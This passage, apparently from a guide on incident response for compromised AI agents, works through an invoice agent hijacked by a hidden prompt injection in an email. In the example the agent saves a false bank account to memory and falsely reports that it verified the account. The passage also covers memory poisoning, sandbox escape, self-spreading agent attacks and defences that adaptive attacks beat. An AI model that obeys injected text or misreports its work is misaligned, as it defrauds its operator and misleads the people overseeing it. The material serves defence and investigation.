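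- 60 minutes: 3,600 seconds ÷ 3 = 1,200 actions
- 5 minutes: 300 seconds ÷ 3 = 100 actions

These are maximums for a single run. If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the averages are 600 and 50. All the invoice agent's runs together make about 8,300 calls an hour, and a thief with a script could send requests as fast as the payment system accepts them.

The harness has to renew a five-minute token 12 times an hour, and an outage of the authorisation server would stop the agent within five minutes. These drawbacks are acceptable for an agent that can move money. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) goes further and recommends short-lived credentials that each cover a single action, where the system allows it.

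#### How a service learns of a revocation

Some services use token introspection, an extension to OAuth, to check with the authorisation server whether a token is still active. Checking at every call slows the service down, so it may reuse each result for a short time. If it reuses results for 30 seconds, an agent that makes a call every three seconds can make up to ten more calls after its token is revoked.

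The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets the issuer announce the change. The payment system subscribes to a stream of security events and receives a signed message when something changes. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the messages, including one for a revoked session. After receiving that message, the payment system could refuse the agent's token within seconds. Both sides have to support the framework, and the receiving service still chooses how to react, so a company needs to test the whole sequence with each service its agent uses.

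Many services will support neither method, so the team needs a procedure that works without them:

1. Block the agent's account in each receiving system, starting with the one where it can do the most damage. This takes effect even if the access token is still valid.
2. Revoke the refresh token or disable the secret, so that the agent can't obtain new access tokens.
3. Try the old token and confirm that each system refuses it.
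4. Look for access that the agent created during the incident, and revoke that too.

The third step is easy to skip. Help Net Security recommends testing access after a shutdown, because an agent's credentials can stay on the permissions list for months after the agent is removed from the inventory. For the last step, Mitiga's co-founder suggests looking for new OAuth applications and new webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another).

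### Cases where the usual actions fall short

#### Pooled service accounts

Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* cites a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, in which about three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other software that calls their systems. Help Net Security observes that when several programs share a token, nobody can tell which permissions belong to the agent. NHI Management Group adds that revoking one session of a pooled account may leave other sessions active.

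If the invoice agent shared its payment account with the payroll system, revoking the credential on payday would delay everyone's wages. The payment system might be able to block the agent's server while still accepting requests from payroll. That would stop an agent misled by a malicious email, but not a thief using the credential from another machine. The team could instead issue payroll a new credential and then revoke the old one, but this may take an hour. If a thief is already using the credential, the commander should accept late wages and revoke it immediately.

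#### Agents hosted by a vendor

A customer can't pause a run on a vendor's harness. It can only close off its own systems and ask the vendor to pause the run. According to Mitiga's co-founder, the October guidance tells labs to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control", so customers have to revoke the access they granted.

A vendor that disconnects a compromised agent can leave attackers' changes in customers' environments without being able to see them all. A similar problem arose in a recent supply-chain attack that did not involve a compromised agent. In autumn 2026, the software supplier ConnectWise disabled the affected connections of its cloud backup product after attackers had compromised application identities connected to the company. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* reports that the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers'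 cloud environments, and that they added credentials or changed permissions in some of them. ConnectWise could not determine from its own investigation what had happened in every customer's environment, so customers had to check for themselves. Customers also temporarily could not make or restore backups.

#### Scheduled jobs

Before it stops, an agent can schedule a job or hand another agent an unfinished task, as Help Net Security notes. A scheduled job may run under the scheduler's own account, in which case revoking the agent's credentials won't stop it. The team should list every job, mailbox rule and webhook created since the suspected start of the incident and disable any it can't explain, keeping them for investigators. Help Net Security recommends sorting unfinished work by whether anyone can undo it. The team should therefore deal with a job that sends payments tonight before a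 draft email.

#### Agents that depend on one another

If an agent has handed tasks to sub-agents, NHI Management Group advises simultaneously revoking the parent's identity and every credential issued under it. If responders revoke them one at a time, the remaining sub-agents can continue the task. Responders therefore need a list of the sub-agents and their credentials, which they can get from the delegation chain in the log.

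Stopping an agent can also cause errors in systems that rely on it. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent keeps a customer record up to date and a renewal system reads the record every Monday. After someone deletes the agent, the renewal system sends a quote based on weeks-old information. It carries on as normal because it can still read the old record, whereas a system that needs an answer from the agent would usually fail visibly. Containment therefore includes telling the owners of downstream systems that the agent has stopped, so they can pause those systems or find another source for the data.

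### Whether to copy the evidence first

Microsoft says the principle of containing an incident before investigating it still applies to AI systems. Responders first act to stop the harm, then investigate while containment continues. However, stopping an agent can destroy evidence that investigators need. NHI Management Group warns that attempts to reconstruct an attack tend to fail when logs are sparse and the attack passed through short-lived identities that disappear before the investigation begins.

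Agents are especially prone to losing evidence. A restart can erase temporary files, programs the agent has started and any context the harness hasn't saved yet. Some good safety measures make this loss more likely. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, which may delete itself when the run ends. The same agencies want operators to preserve the environment for investigators, so an operator that follows both recommendations needs a way to turn off the deletion.

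Responders should contain the agent before copying evidence if it is doing irreversible harm, such as leaking confidential files, or if it can tamper with the evidence. They should also contain it first if the harness has already sent complete records to another machine, because waiting then gains very little. Copying first makes sense if the only copy of the evidence is in the running system and either the harm has ended or another control is holding it back. For example, a responder who has already held a suspicious payment can take a few minutes to copy the agent's state.

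The usual middle course is to pause the agent, copy its state and then shut it down. Pausing stops the harness from executing tool calls but keeps its process in memory. An agent that makes a call every three seconds would make 40 more calls during a two-minute copy if it weren't paused. The team also has to stop the platform from deleting the idle process. A pause doesn't affect stolen tokens or requests that other systems have already accepted, so the team has to block those separately while it copies.

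Conventional responders do something similar. In May 2026, CISA discovered that a contractor's personal GitHub account had exposed some of the agency's cloud keys and code. *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026) describes how the agency removed the repository from public view and preserved a copy for the investigation. The agency also took its development environment offline and reset the associated credentials.

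### Key practice 6

Key practice 6 of the October guidance covers mitigation and shutdown. According to National Law Review, it calls for operators to:

- shut down the affected trajectories automatically
- pause similar agents
- revoke the credentials that the agents accessed
- rebuild compromised environments and remove anything that would let the activity resume, such as code backdoors and hidden communication channels

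It is sensible to permanently shut down the agents that caused the incident but only pause similar agents, which can continue once investigators have checked them.

The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitor outages or tampering. The last is the most demanding for a business because it can require shutting down an agent that has done nothing wrong. A lab can stop a test run with little effect on anyone outside. If the invoice agent's destination rule crashes, stopping the agent delays suppliers, while holding payments until the rule works again protects almost as well. An unexplained change to the monitor's settings is more serious and justifies stopping the agent.

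Practice 6 depends on preparation under practice 1, where NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and to build ways to block, contain or terminate agent activity quickly. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. People using AI carried out these attacks, which is a different problem from a compromised agent, but responders have just as little time. According to Eurasia Review, the FBI said in November that some campaigns using ARTEX, an automated hacking framework, had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

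Advance authorisation for the invoice agent could be one page long. The on-call analyst may hold any payment until the next bank deadline, or block an email or a memory entry, without asking anyone. Only the incident commander may stop the agent or revoke its credentials. If the commander doesn't answer within ten minutes, a named deputy decides.

### Containing the invoice agent, minute by minute

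Suppose the payment system sends its queue to the bank at 17:00 each day. The company has adopted that one-page policy, and the malicious email arrives on the morning of 3 November.

- **10:42** The destination rule fires as the agent prepares a payment to the account ending 7731. Three seconds later, the agent saves the false number to memory. The run ends within half a minute.
- **10:44** The analyst on call opens the alert and holds the whole payment queue. This delays nobody before 17:00. The agent keeps running and starts about 14 new runs a minute.
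- **10:46** The analyst finds the false number in note 55102 and blocks all runs from reading it. The analyst also blocks new memory entries, so runs have to look up supplier details each time. The note stays in the store as evidence.
- **10:48** A search for the email's message ID shows that only one run read it. The analyst moves the email to a restricted folder that the agent can't open.
- **10:50** The incident commander declares a critical incident, because the agent can make payments. The run has ended, so there is nothing to pause, and the harness has already sent its records to another machine. The commander asks the platform engineer to stop any routine deletion of the harness's temporary files.
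- **10:54** A script compares the queued payments with the supplier database. The queue holds about 15,000 payments prepared since 17:00 the day before, and 29 of them go to accounts that differ from the database.
- **10:57** The commander releases all but the 29 payments for the 17:00 transfer and requires approval for any new payment to a changed account. A clerk starts phoning the 29 suppliers, using the numbers in the database. At five minutes a call, this takes less than two and a half hours.

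The team has contained the known harm within OWASP's 15-minute target without stopping the agent. Shutting the agent down at 10:44 would have held up about 180 invoices by 10:57 and left the false payment in the queue. The comparison with the database also covers any emails the team hasn't found that redirect payments in the same way. It wouldn't reveal emails written for other purposes, so the team has to keep searching other runs.

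The commander left the four credentials active because the log contained no sign that they had leaked. During the run, the agent had only read the email, looked up the supplier, prepared the payment and written to memory. If the payment token had appeared on an unfamiliar server, the team would have blocked the payment account first and dealt with the email afterwards. If the search had found several malicious emails with different aims, the commander would have paused all new runs.

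The queue made most of this possible. If the payment system had sent each payment immediately, or if nobody had read the alert until the evening, the money would have left before the analyst could act, and only an automatic check before payment could have stopped it. Someone would then have to call the bank at once and ask it to recall the payment. The analyst would still have to block the note, or the next genuine invoice from that supplier would trigger a second payment to the attacker.

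## Investigating what the agent did

By 10:57 on 3 November, the team has held the suspicious payment and blocked the false note, but doesn't yet know why the agent changed the bank account or whether it changed anything else. Investigators do best to start with what happened, because they can establish that from the logs even if they never learn the cause.

### Evidence to preserve

Amazon Web Services (2026) advises customers to map every AI log source to the questions an investigator will ask. A map for an agent could look like this:

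| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context of each model call | What had the model read before it acted? | Whoever runs the harness |
| Memory entries, with old versions and reads | What did earlier runs leave behind, and which runs used it? | Whoever runs the memory store |
| Tool definitions and results | Did a tool's description or answer mislead the model? | Whoever runs the harness |
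| Instructions, permission rules and harness version, with their history | What did the operator tell the agent to do and allow it to do? | The operator |
| Model version and settings | Had the model changed, and can anyone still run the same one? | The provider, with a copy of the version name in the harness's log |
| Sandbox and host logs | What did programs started by the agent do? | Whoever runs the servers |
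| Network logs | Did data leave, and where did it go? | Whoever runs the network |
| Refused actions | What else did the agent try? | Whoever runs the harness |
| Logs of the receiving systems | Which actions took effect? | The owner of each system |
| Weights, checkpoints and training data | Did training or a backdoor cause the behaviour? | The model's developer |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks such evidence by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run the model disappears first, followed by the context, data in transit and the harness's working memory. Logs, document stores and the agent's memory last longer, and the weights and training data last longest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the most short-lived evidence they can reach. A company that rents its model can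 usually reach only the middle of the ranking, since chip memory is almost impossible to recover and the provider keeps the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their method on real investigations.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers, leaves on a disk. They compared copies of the disk from before and after each task. The session transcripts were the richest source, with messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the provider had returned. But OpenClaw did not reliably keep the full context that the model received. Gruber and Hilgert could partly rebuild old memory files from the agent's recorded edits, but this misses changes a person made directly.

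OpenClaw also deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when it starts up. A responder who restarts the assistant two days after an incident could therefore erase the log of that incident. Transcripts are safer, because OpenClaw renames them rather than deleting them when someone deletes a session.

### Key practice 5

Practice 5 of the October guidance covers collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. According to National Law Review, the agencies want operators to preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), environments, and sandbox and network logs, as far as the investigation needs them. Operators should also keep tamper-resistant logs that let them reconstruct trajectories, and check whether similar agents took part or had the same weakness in their controls. A company that rents its model has no weights to preserve, but it can ask the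 provider to keep that version available.

The practice also calls for people to verify the key facts and for models from a different family than the original to cross-check them, because a related model is more likely to repeat the same mistake. Even models from different families can agree on something the evidence does not establish.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how a correct answer can lack support. The researchers used 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. They had asked each agent to cite its inputs by short codes such as "in-3". Two language models then had to find which earlier records contained a value, such as an account number, and which of those records the agent had cited.

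In one condition, the researchers withheld the table that linked the codes to the records. Anthropic's Sonnet still found every earlier appearance of the values. In 28 cases, identifying the record the agent had cited required the table, but Sonnet named a record in 26 of them and was correct in 22. In an investigation, those 22 answers would be lucky guesses, because nothing in the evidence linked the code to the record. When the researchers supplied the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

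The test covers one simulated bank and a narrow kind of question, but it suggests two precautions. The harness should save the link between each citation and its source, and the person who verifies a fact should open the original record instead of comparing two models' answers. In the invoice case, a person needs only a few minutes to check the key facts, which are the two account numbers, the hidden sentence and whether the money left.

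### A timeline of the invoice incident

To build a timeline, investigators match entries from different systems that describe the same event. The trace ID `run-08917` links the agent's tool calls to entries in the payment system and the supplier database. The mail server has no field for a trace ID, so the team matches the email by its message ID.

| Time on 3 November (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
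| 10:41:31 | The email reaches the shared mailbox | Mail server, with its clock corrected |
| 10:41:55 | The run reads the email | Trajectory; mail server, with its clock corrected |
| 10:41:58 | The run looks up supplier 20417 and receives the account ending 0294 | Trajectory; supplier database |
| 10:42:04 | The run prepares a payment to the account ending 7731 | Trajectory; payment system |
| 10:42:07 | The run saves 7731 to memory as "confirmed" | Trajectory; memory store |
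| 10:42:13 | The run ends and reports that it checked and confirmed the new account | The agent's account only |
| 10:44 | The analyst holds the payment queue | Payment system |
| 17:00 | The day's transfer leaves without the payment to 7731 | Bank interface; the bank's receipt |

The mail server's clock is 11 seconds fast. The server recorded the agent reading the email at 10:42:06, but the trajectory, whose times match those of the supplier database and the payment system, records the same read at 10:41:55. Other emails show the same difference, so the team subtracts 11 seconds from all the mail server's entries. Without this correction, the agent would appear to have read the email two seconds after the payment request. The team might then conclude that it chose the new account before reading the email and acted unprompted.

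The agent's final report conflicts with the database's log on a more important point. The agent wrote that it had checked the new account against the supplier record and confirmed it. The log shows that the agent did look up the supplier, but the record contained the old account.

To settle this, the team first checks that the database log is complete by comparing its query count for that hour with the count in the harness's log. It then looks for any other way the agent could have confirmed the change. The agent has no tool for phoning or writing to suppliers, and the mailbox contains no separate message from the supplier about a new account. Finally, a person opens the original email and finds the hidden sentence telling the agent to record the change as confirmed. The team therefore records that the agent did the lookup but did not confirm the change.

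A mismatch between records can also point to tampering. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in its transcript, which may mean that someone edited the transcript.

The timeline identifies the malicious email, but the developers may also need to find the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) calls this the compromise entry point. In its example, a user reports a poisoning incident in GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent. After an analyst used the logs to rule out unrelated code, 1,518 candidates remained, and checking them by hand took hours. The invoice agent has only one tool for reading mail, so the search should be much shorter.

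### How far the incident spread

The investigation now has to cover more than one run. The team can draw the delegation chain as a graph, with people, agents and systems as points and the authority or access between them as lines. The lines should show the permissions in force during the incident, because they may have changed since.

```
Head of accounts payable
  └─ Job scheduler
       └─ Invoice agent, run-08917
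            ├─ reads ──────────────> Shared mailbox
            ├─ reads ──────────────> Supplier database
            ├─ prepares payments ──> Payment system ──> Bank
            └─ reads and writes ───> Memory store ────> Later runs
```

The agent can reach everything below it. The team then separates what the agent accessed during the run from what it could have accessed, and traces the effects of anything it changed on later runs and other systems.

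| Category | In the invoice incident | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Touched | One email, supplier record 20417, one payment and note 55102 | Tool calls, matched to the receiving systems' logs |
| Could have touched | All other messages, supplier records, pending payments and notes | Permissions in force at 10:42 |
| Consumed later | Nothing: no other run read the note, and the payment never reached the bank | The memory store's record of reads; the bank interface |

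At 14 runs a minute, about 60 other runs were active between when the agent saved the note and when the analyst blocked it at 10:46. Any of them could have read it. If one had, the team would add that run to the graph, list everything it wrote, and look for runs and systems that used those outputs. The team would stop when it found nothing new. This search is deliberately too broad. It includes runs that read a false note without acting on it, so someone still has to check what each run did.

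The attacker may have sent similar emails before 3 November, so the team also has to search earlier saved contexts for the sender, the hidden sentence and the account ending 7731. It runs the same search on the saved contexts of similar agents.

If the relevant logs are missing, the team can't rule out any action the agent's access allowed. The same applies to the payment key if a thief has used it directly, because the agent's trajectory doesn't include the thief's actions.

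Sub-agents can obscure who made a request. In OpenClaw, the task that a parent agent gives a sub-agent appears in the sub-agent's transcript as a message from the user, so someone who read only that transcript might think a person had asked for the action. Gruber and Hilgert trace such tasks back through the session IDs that connect parent and child. OpenClaw also keeps a list of its sub-agents, but it may delete a sub-agent's entry as soon as the sub-agent finishes, and by default it keeps no entry for much more than an hour.

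### Replaying the incident

Investigators often test a suspected cause by giving the system the same input again, but a language model doesn't always respond the same way. Gruber and Hilgert found this even when they changed none of the settings they controlled. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw could either create a scheduled job or edit a file of periodic tasks, and each action left different evidence on the disk.

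Part of the variation comes from sampling, since a model picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Setting it to zero reduces the variation, but Yun and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee identical output from a hosted model. The agent's memory and the responses from outside services may also have changed since the incident.

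The provider may have replaced the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable record that ties an action to the exact model version, configuration and retrieved data behind it. They describe this capability as missing, so for now customers have to rely on the version name the provider returned.

The invoice team should replay the run in an isolated copy, with the memory as it was before 10:42 and tools that return the saved results. If the agent makes a call during the replay that it never made in the original run, the team has to invent a plausible result.

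If the hidden sentence triggers the change in 10% of runs, the team has about a 90% chance of seeing the change at least once in 22 independent replays. If the trigger rate is 1%, the team needs 230 replays for the same chance.

If nothing changes in 22 replays, the trigger rate could still be up to about 13% at 95% confidence, and the result applies only to the model and data used in the replays. A much lower rate can be enough for an attacker. If each email works 1% of the time, sending 100 gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Failing to reproduce the change also doesn't mean that the agent acted unprompted, and it doesn't affect the timeline, which is based on records of the original run.

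If the change does recur, the team needs to compare replays with and without the hidden sentence. Suppose the change appears in three of 22 replays with the sentence and in none of 22 without it. Even if the sentence made no difference, all three would fall in the first group about 12% of the time. If the team instead runs 100 replays of each version, and the change appears in ten with the sentence and none without it, that chance drops below 0.1%. At half a minute each, the 200 replays would take less than two hours.

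Yun and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that was too small to answer this question. The researchers had only one suitable incident, which they replayed twice unchanged and twice without the suspected source. The incident didn't recur in any of the four replays, so they couldn't tell whether that source had caused it.

### Telling the causes apart

The same false payment could come from an injected instruction, an uninstructed action, a faulty configuration or a stolen credential.

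| Cause | Main evidence | What can mislead the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The receiving system has a request with no matching tool call, often from an unfamiliar server | The harness lost a record, or the agent sent the request from a program it had written |
| Faulty configuration | The operator's own instructions, tool descriptions or rules led to the action, and other runs have the same fault | An attacker changed the configuration |
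| Injected instruction | Text from an outsider asked for the action and entered the context before it | The text was present, but something else caused the action |
| Uninstructed action | The complete context contains no request for the action, and it broke the operator's rules | Part of the context is missing, or an earlier run read the instruction and saved its result to memory |

It makes sense to check for a stolen credential first, because matching requests to tool calls is quick and a thief may still be active. Investigators can then check the configuration by comparing the current version with earlier ones and looking for the same behaviour in other runs. The possibility that the agent acted without instruction comes last, because they can only establish it by ruling out the alternatives, which requires a complete record of what the agent read.

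In the invoice incident, the payment request came from the harness's server and matches a tool call in the trajectory, so the agent sent it, not a thief. The operator's instructions had not changed, and they didn't tell the agent to accept new accounts by email. Before the payment, the account ending 7731 appears in the context only in the hidden sentence, and the agent did exactly what that sentence instructed. This is strong evidence of an injected instruction. The configuration also contributed, because policy 3 let the agent mark an account as confirmed without human approval.

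Some cases will remain unresolved. Gruber and Hilgert classify actions as directly instructed, interpreted from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. The last category gives investigators an alternative to blaming the model whenever they can't find an attacker. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of causes includes harmful behaviour by a system that is working as designed, so that investigators don't assume every incident is an attack.

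#### The agent's stated reasoning

Suppose the invoice agent's reasoning includes the sentence "The supplier has confirmed its new account." This helps the investigator find the source of the claim, but it doesn't prove that the hidden sentence caused the payment. A plausible explanation may leave out what influenced the model. Gruber and Hilgert cite research in which reasoning models often failed to mention cues that had shaped their answers. So the email could have influenced the agent even if the reasoning never mentions it.

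The investigator may not have the model's full reasoning either. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores only the reasoning that the model provider returns, which may be the full text or just a summary with an encrypted version of the rest, depending on the model. They found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and helpful, but a summary can still omit a detail the investigator needs. The source of the account number and the comparison of replays are stronger evidence because neither depends on the model's explanation.

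#### How access limits the conclusion

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the limits with a fictional financial firm whose assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs and the assistant's document store, and finds that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, but it can't inspect the model. The model provider can inspect it, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator has only the assistant's outputs and later learns that the provider has updated the model, so it can show a pattern of harm but not the cause.

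In the example, the firm's report assigns high confidence to the claim that training data was poisoned, medium to its account of how the harm passed through the firm's systems, and low to what the regulator observed from outside. Grading claims separately is good practice, but "high" seems too strong for the poisoning claim, which is the provider's finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has an interest in the result, since it may affect who pays for the damage. A customer should therefore ask for the evidence and have someone independent examine it.

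## Removing the cause and returning the agent to service

The investigation traced the false payment to a hidden sentence in an email and to policy 3, which let the invoice agent mark a bank account as confirmed. Restarting the agent would fix neither problem. It would clear the text of any runs in progress, but note 55102 would stay in the memory store, the payment would stay on hold, and another email with a hidden sentence could have the same effect.

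### Where a compromise survives a restart

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) warns that replacing the model may not end an incident, because malicious text can survive in any store the agent reads. It recommends rebuilding each store from a clean source that the agent could not have altered. Matsuoka based this advice on an analysis of published attacks and did not test it experimentally. The table lists where malicious text is usually hidden.

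| Where the compromise survives | How to clean it | Trusted source to rebuild from |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Delete false entries and everything derived from them, or rebuild the whole store | The records the entries came from, such as the supplier database |
| Retrieval index | Remove the bad document and regenerate its part of the index | Original documents that a person has reviewed |
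| Saved summaries | Delete them and generate new ones | Memory and documents, after cleaning |
| Operator's instructions (the system prompt) and permission rules | Compare them with the approved version, then install that version again | A version history that the agent can't edit |
| Plugins and tool definitions | Remove them and reinstall fixed versions | A list of approved versions with their hashes |
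| Scheduled jobs and start-up commands | Copy them as evidence, delete them all and recreate those that have an owner | The list of approved jobs |
| Code the agent wrote | Go back to the last reviewed version and rebuild the programs from it | A code repository that accepts only reviewed changes |
| Other agents that synchronise with this one | Stop synchronisation, clean every agent, then start it again | The sources above, for each agent |

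NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to map and restrict such places before an incident. A company could do this by adding a column to its agent inventory.

#### Memory

The invoice team could delete note 55102 and keep the rest of the memory, because the log shows that no other run read the note. If a nightly job had condensed the notes into supplier profiles, the false number could also be in a profile that contains no trace of the email, and the team would have to delete that profile too.

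Restoring the previous night's backup would discard the genuine changes made since then and bring back any undiscovered false entry from an earlier attack. Matsuoka advises teams to rebuild memory from records of known origin instead of restoring a database whose contents they can't account for. This is easy for the invoice agent because the supplier database holds every account number. The team can delete all bank details from memory and have each run look them up. The analyst imposed this on 3 November as an emergency measure, and the team has little reason to lift it.

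In its playbook for memory injection, CoSAI also tells teams to reset or retrain the agent if the attack changed how it plans. A reset is better where possible. Matsuoka cautions that further training may reduce the risk from a compromised model but doesn't establish that the behaviour has gone.

#### Retrieval indexes

A retrieval index is usually a vector store, which stores copies of text passages with their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each passage's meaning. Deleting a malicious document from its folder can therefore leave a copy in the index that the agent can still retrieve.

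CoSAI's playbook for poisoned retrieval calls for removing suspect items from the index, having a person review them, and regenerating the embeddings for those that pass. CoSAI wrote it for false tags attached to documents, so the reviewer checks only the tags. To find a hidden instruction, the reviewer also has to read the document in the form the model receives, because white text on a white background is invisible on screen.

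CoSAI has a third playbook for attacks that poison memory and retrieval together. All three playbooks end with recording the incident as soon as the store is clean. None has a step for checking that the cleaning worked or for dealing with what the agent did while the bad entry was there. CoSAI's general guidance does call for penetration tests and attempts to reproduce the attack, which a team can add to the playbooks.

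#### Synchronisation, code and backups

Suppose two agents exchange notes every ten minutes. If the team cleans the first agent at 12:00 and the second at 12:15, the exchange at 12:10 may copy the false note back to the first. The team has to stop the exchanges before cleaning either agent.

Code that an agent leaves behind is a risk because other software may run it later. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* describes seven case studies of coding tools in which a restricted agent escaped its sandbox through trusted software outside it. For example, an agent could edit a build script that later runs with a developer's permissions. Matsuoka therefore recommends listing start-up commands and code editor tasks individually.

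Companies already have a method for testing backups after ransomware attacks. According to SC Media's *How to prove ransomware recovery works*, the team restores the backup in an isolated environment and records which copy passed the scan, where it ran and what the integrity checks found. A message that the backup job succeeded does not prove any of this. A malware scan will not detect a false bank account number, so the invoice team would also have to compare every restored account number with the supplier database. Matsuoka also recommends denying ordinary agents access to backup accounts and keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

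### Undoing what the agent did

Deleting the note prevents further payments to the attacker, but it doesn't recover money already sent. The team also has to review the agent's actions and sort them by what it can still do about each. The team can completely undo a reversible action. It can't undo a compensable action, but it can offset the effects with a second action. For an irreversible action, it can only limit the consequences.

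The invoice agent has no tool for sending email, but the table includes two emails because many similar agents do.

| Action | Class | What the team does | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a database record that nobody has read since | Reversible | Restores the old value | Nothing |
| Changed a database record that other runs have used | Compensable | Restores the old value and corrects each result | Delays and extra work |
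| Sent an email with false information | Compensable | Sends a correction | Anything the recipient did before reading it |
| Sent an email with confidential data | Irreversible | Replaces any passwords in it and informs those affected | The recipient's copy |
| Prepared a payment that is still in the queue | Reversible | Cancels it and pays the right account | At worst, a short delay |
| Completed a payment | Compensable if the money comes back, otherwise irreversible | Asks the bank to recall it and pays the real supplier | Any money the bank can't recover |

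When restoring the note, the team should check its current version first and restore only the account number. The log contains the old number, ending 0294, and shows that the agent created version 3 of the note. If a later run had saved a version 4 with a genuine change of address, restoring all of version 2 would erase that change.

An email can't reliably be recalled once it has reached another organisation's server. A completed payment is worse for the company because it still owes the supplier the original amount and is out of pocket for the first payment until the bank recovers it. The company should therefore call the bank before doing any work on the database.

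The team traces the agent's outputs into other systems to find every action that needs a remedy. SC Media recommends six kinds of evidence for agent incidents, including a log of this downstream spread and a snapshot of the agent's configuration. A person or a simple script should make the corrections, because the agent would use the same permissions and possibly the same poisoned memory.

Some agent software can return a run to an earlier step, and *TrajAD* is meant to make this easier by identifying the faulty step. Returning to an earlier step restores the agent's context but does not reverse its actions in other systems, such as a payment it has made. Undoing such an action requires a separate operation in the other system, which somebody has to build before the incident.

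The extra cost fits the five countries' preference for reversibility over efficiency. TinyFish quotes their advice that organisations should assume agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and evaluation methods mature. The invoice company can already cancel payments while they wait in the queue for the 17:00 transfer, but that gives it almost a day for a payment prepared just after 17:00 and only a minute for one prepared at 16:59. If payments to changed accounts waited for the following day's transfer, the company would always have at least 24 hours to cancel them. About 40 of the 20,000 daily payments, or 0.2%, would arrive a day later.

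### Why a prompt injection has no patch

A software flaw is usually an error in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines stops the same attack on every updated machine. The hidden sentence in the supplier's email worked without such an error, because the model normally reads emails and the operator's instructions as one text, and it followed the wrong part. Blocking that sentence would leave the attacker free to write another.

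A better filter has the same limitation. Matsuoka cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for many of them. In tests of AgentWorm, a self-spreading attack on agents, a written warning in the agent's instructions cut the success rate from 65% to 37%. A sandbox cut the success rate of the full infection chain to zero, but none of the 82 public configurations that were readable in the same study had the sandbox switched on.

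Developers can still patch ordinary flaws that an injection makes use of, such as the route through which EchoLeak sent data out. For the injection itself, the remedy is to change what the agent can do after it has read malicious text. The invoice company has four kinds of change available:

- **Permissions.** The agent loses the ability to mark an account as confirmed. The harness enforces this, because, as *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* points out, a model's judgement that an action would help its task can't count as permission.
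- **Data paths.** The payment tool no longer accepts an account number. The agent supplies a supplier ID and an amount, and the tool takes the account from the supplier database.
- **Approval.** A clerk phones the supplier before anyone enters a changed account in the database.
- **Filters.** The harness removes invisible text from emails, and the team adds the malicious email to the tests for its injection classifier.

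The change to the data path gives the most protection because an email can no longer determine where the money goes, however the model interprets it. CaMeL, a research system that Matsuoka describes, applies this idea to whole agents by keeping untrusted data from controlling the sequence of actions. It completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee in place, so the restriction would substantially limit a general assistant. The invoice agent loses very little capability because it pays suppliers who are already in a database.

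An injected instruction could still make the agent pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, and an attacker who is also a registered supplier could profit from that. The company could reduce this risk by having the payment tool check each amount against a purchase order.

### Key practice 7

Practice 7 of the October guidance covers the whole recovery stage. According to National Law Review, it calls for operators to:

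- rebuild from verified baselines of the model weights, harness code, container images (packaged copies of software with its settings) and tool configurations
- patch or report any vulnerabilities that the agent exploited
- check that monitors, logging, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions work before the restart
- verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying its trajectory
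- document the decision to resume and the risk that remains, and prepare an after-action report

The baselines in this summary don't include memory or retrieval indexes. A laboratory that gives each test run a fresh environment may have neither, but a deployer should add both, because memory was the main thing to clean in the invoice incident.

The team tests each control by triggering it, rather than relying on a settings page that shows it as "enabled". To test the monitors, the team sends a test invoice and waits for the alert. To test the allowlist, it has the harness try to contact an address that isn't on the list. To test the shutdown mechanism, an engineer starts a batch of runs, stops them and measures how long the last tool call takes to end.

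#### Replaying the incident against the new controls

Investigators need the model when they replay an incident to find its cause, but it is better to start testing the controls without it. The team sends the recorded tool calls from `run-08917` to an isolated copy of the new system. The payment tool should reject the request to pay the account ending 7731, and the memory store should reject the note marked "confirmed". If the team ran the model on the email instead, the model might ignore the hidden sentence and never make the calls that the controls are meant to block.

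The old destination rule fired during the incident, but the old controls depended on an analyst who opened the alert within two minutes. The new controls should stop the payment even if nobody is watching the alerts.

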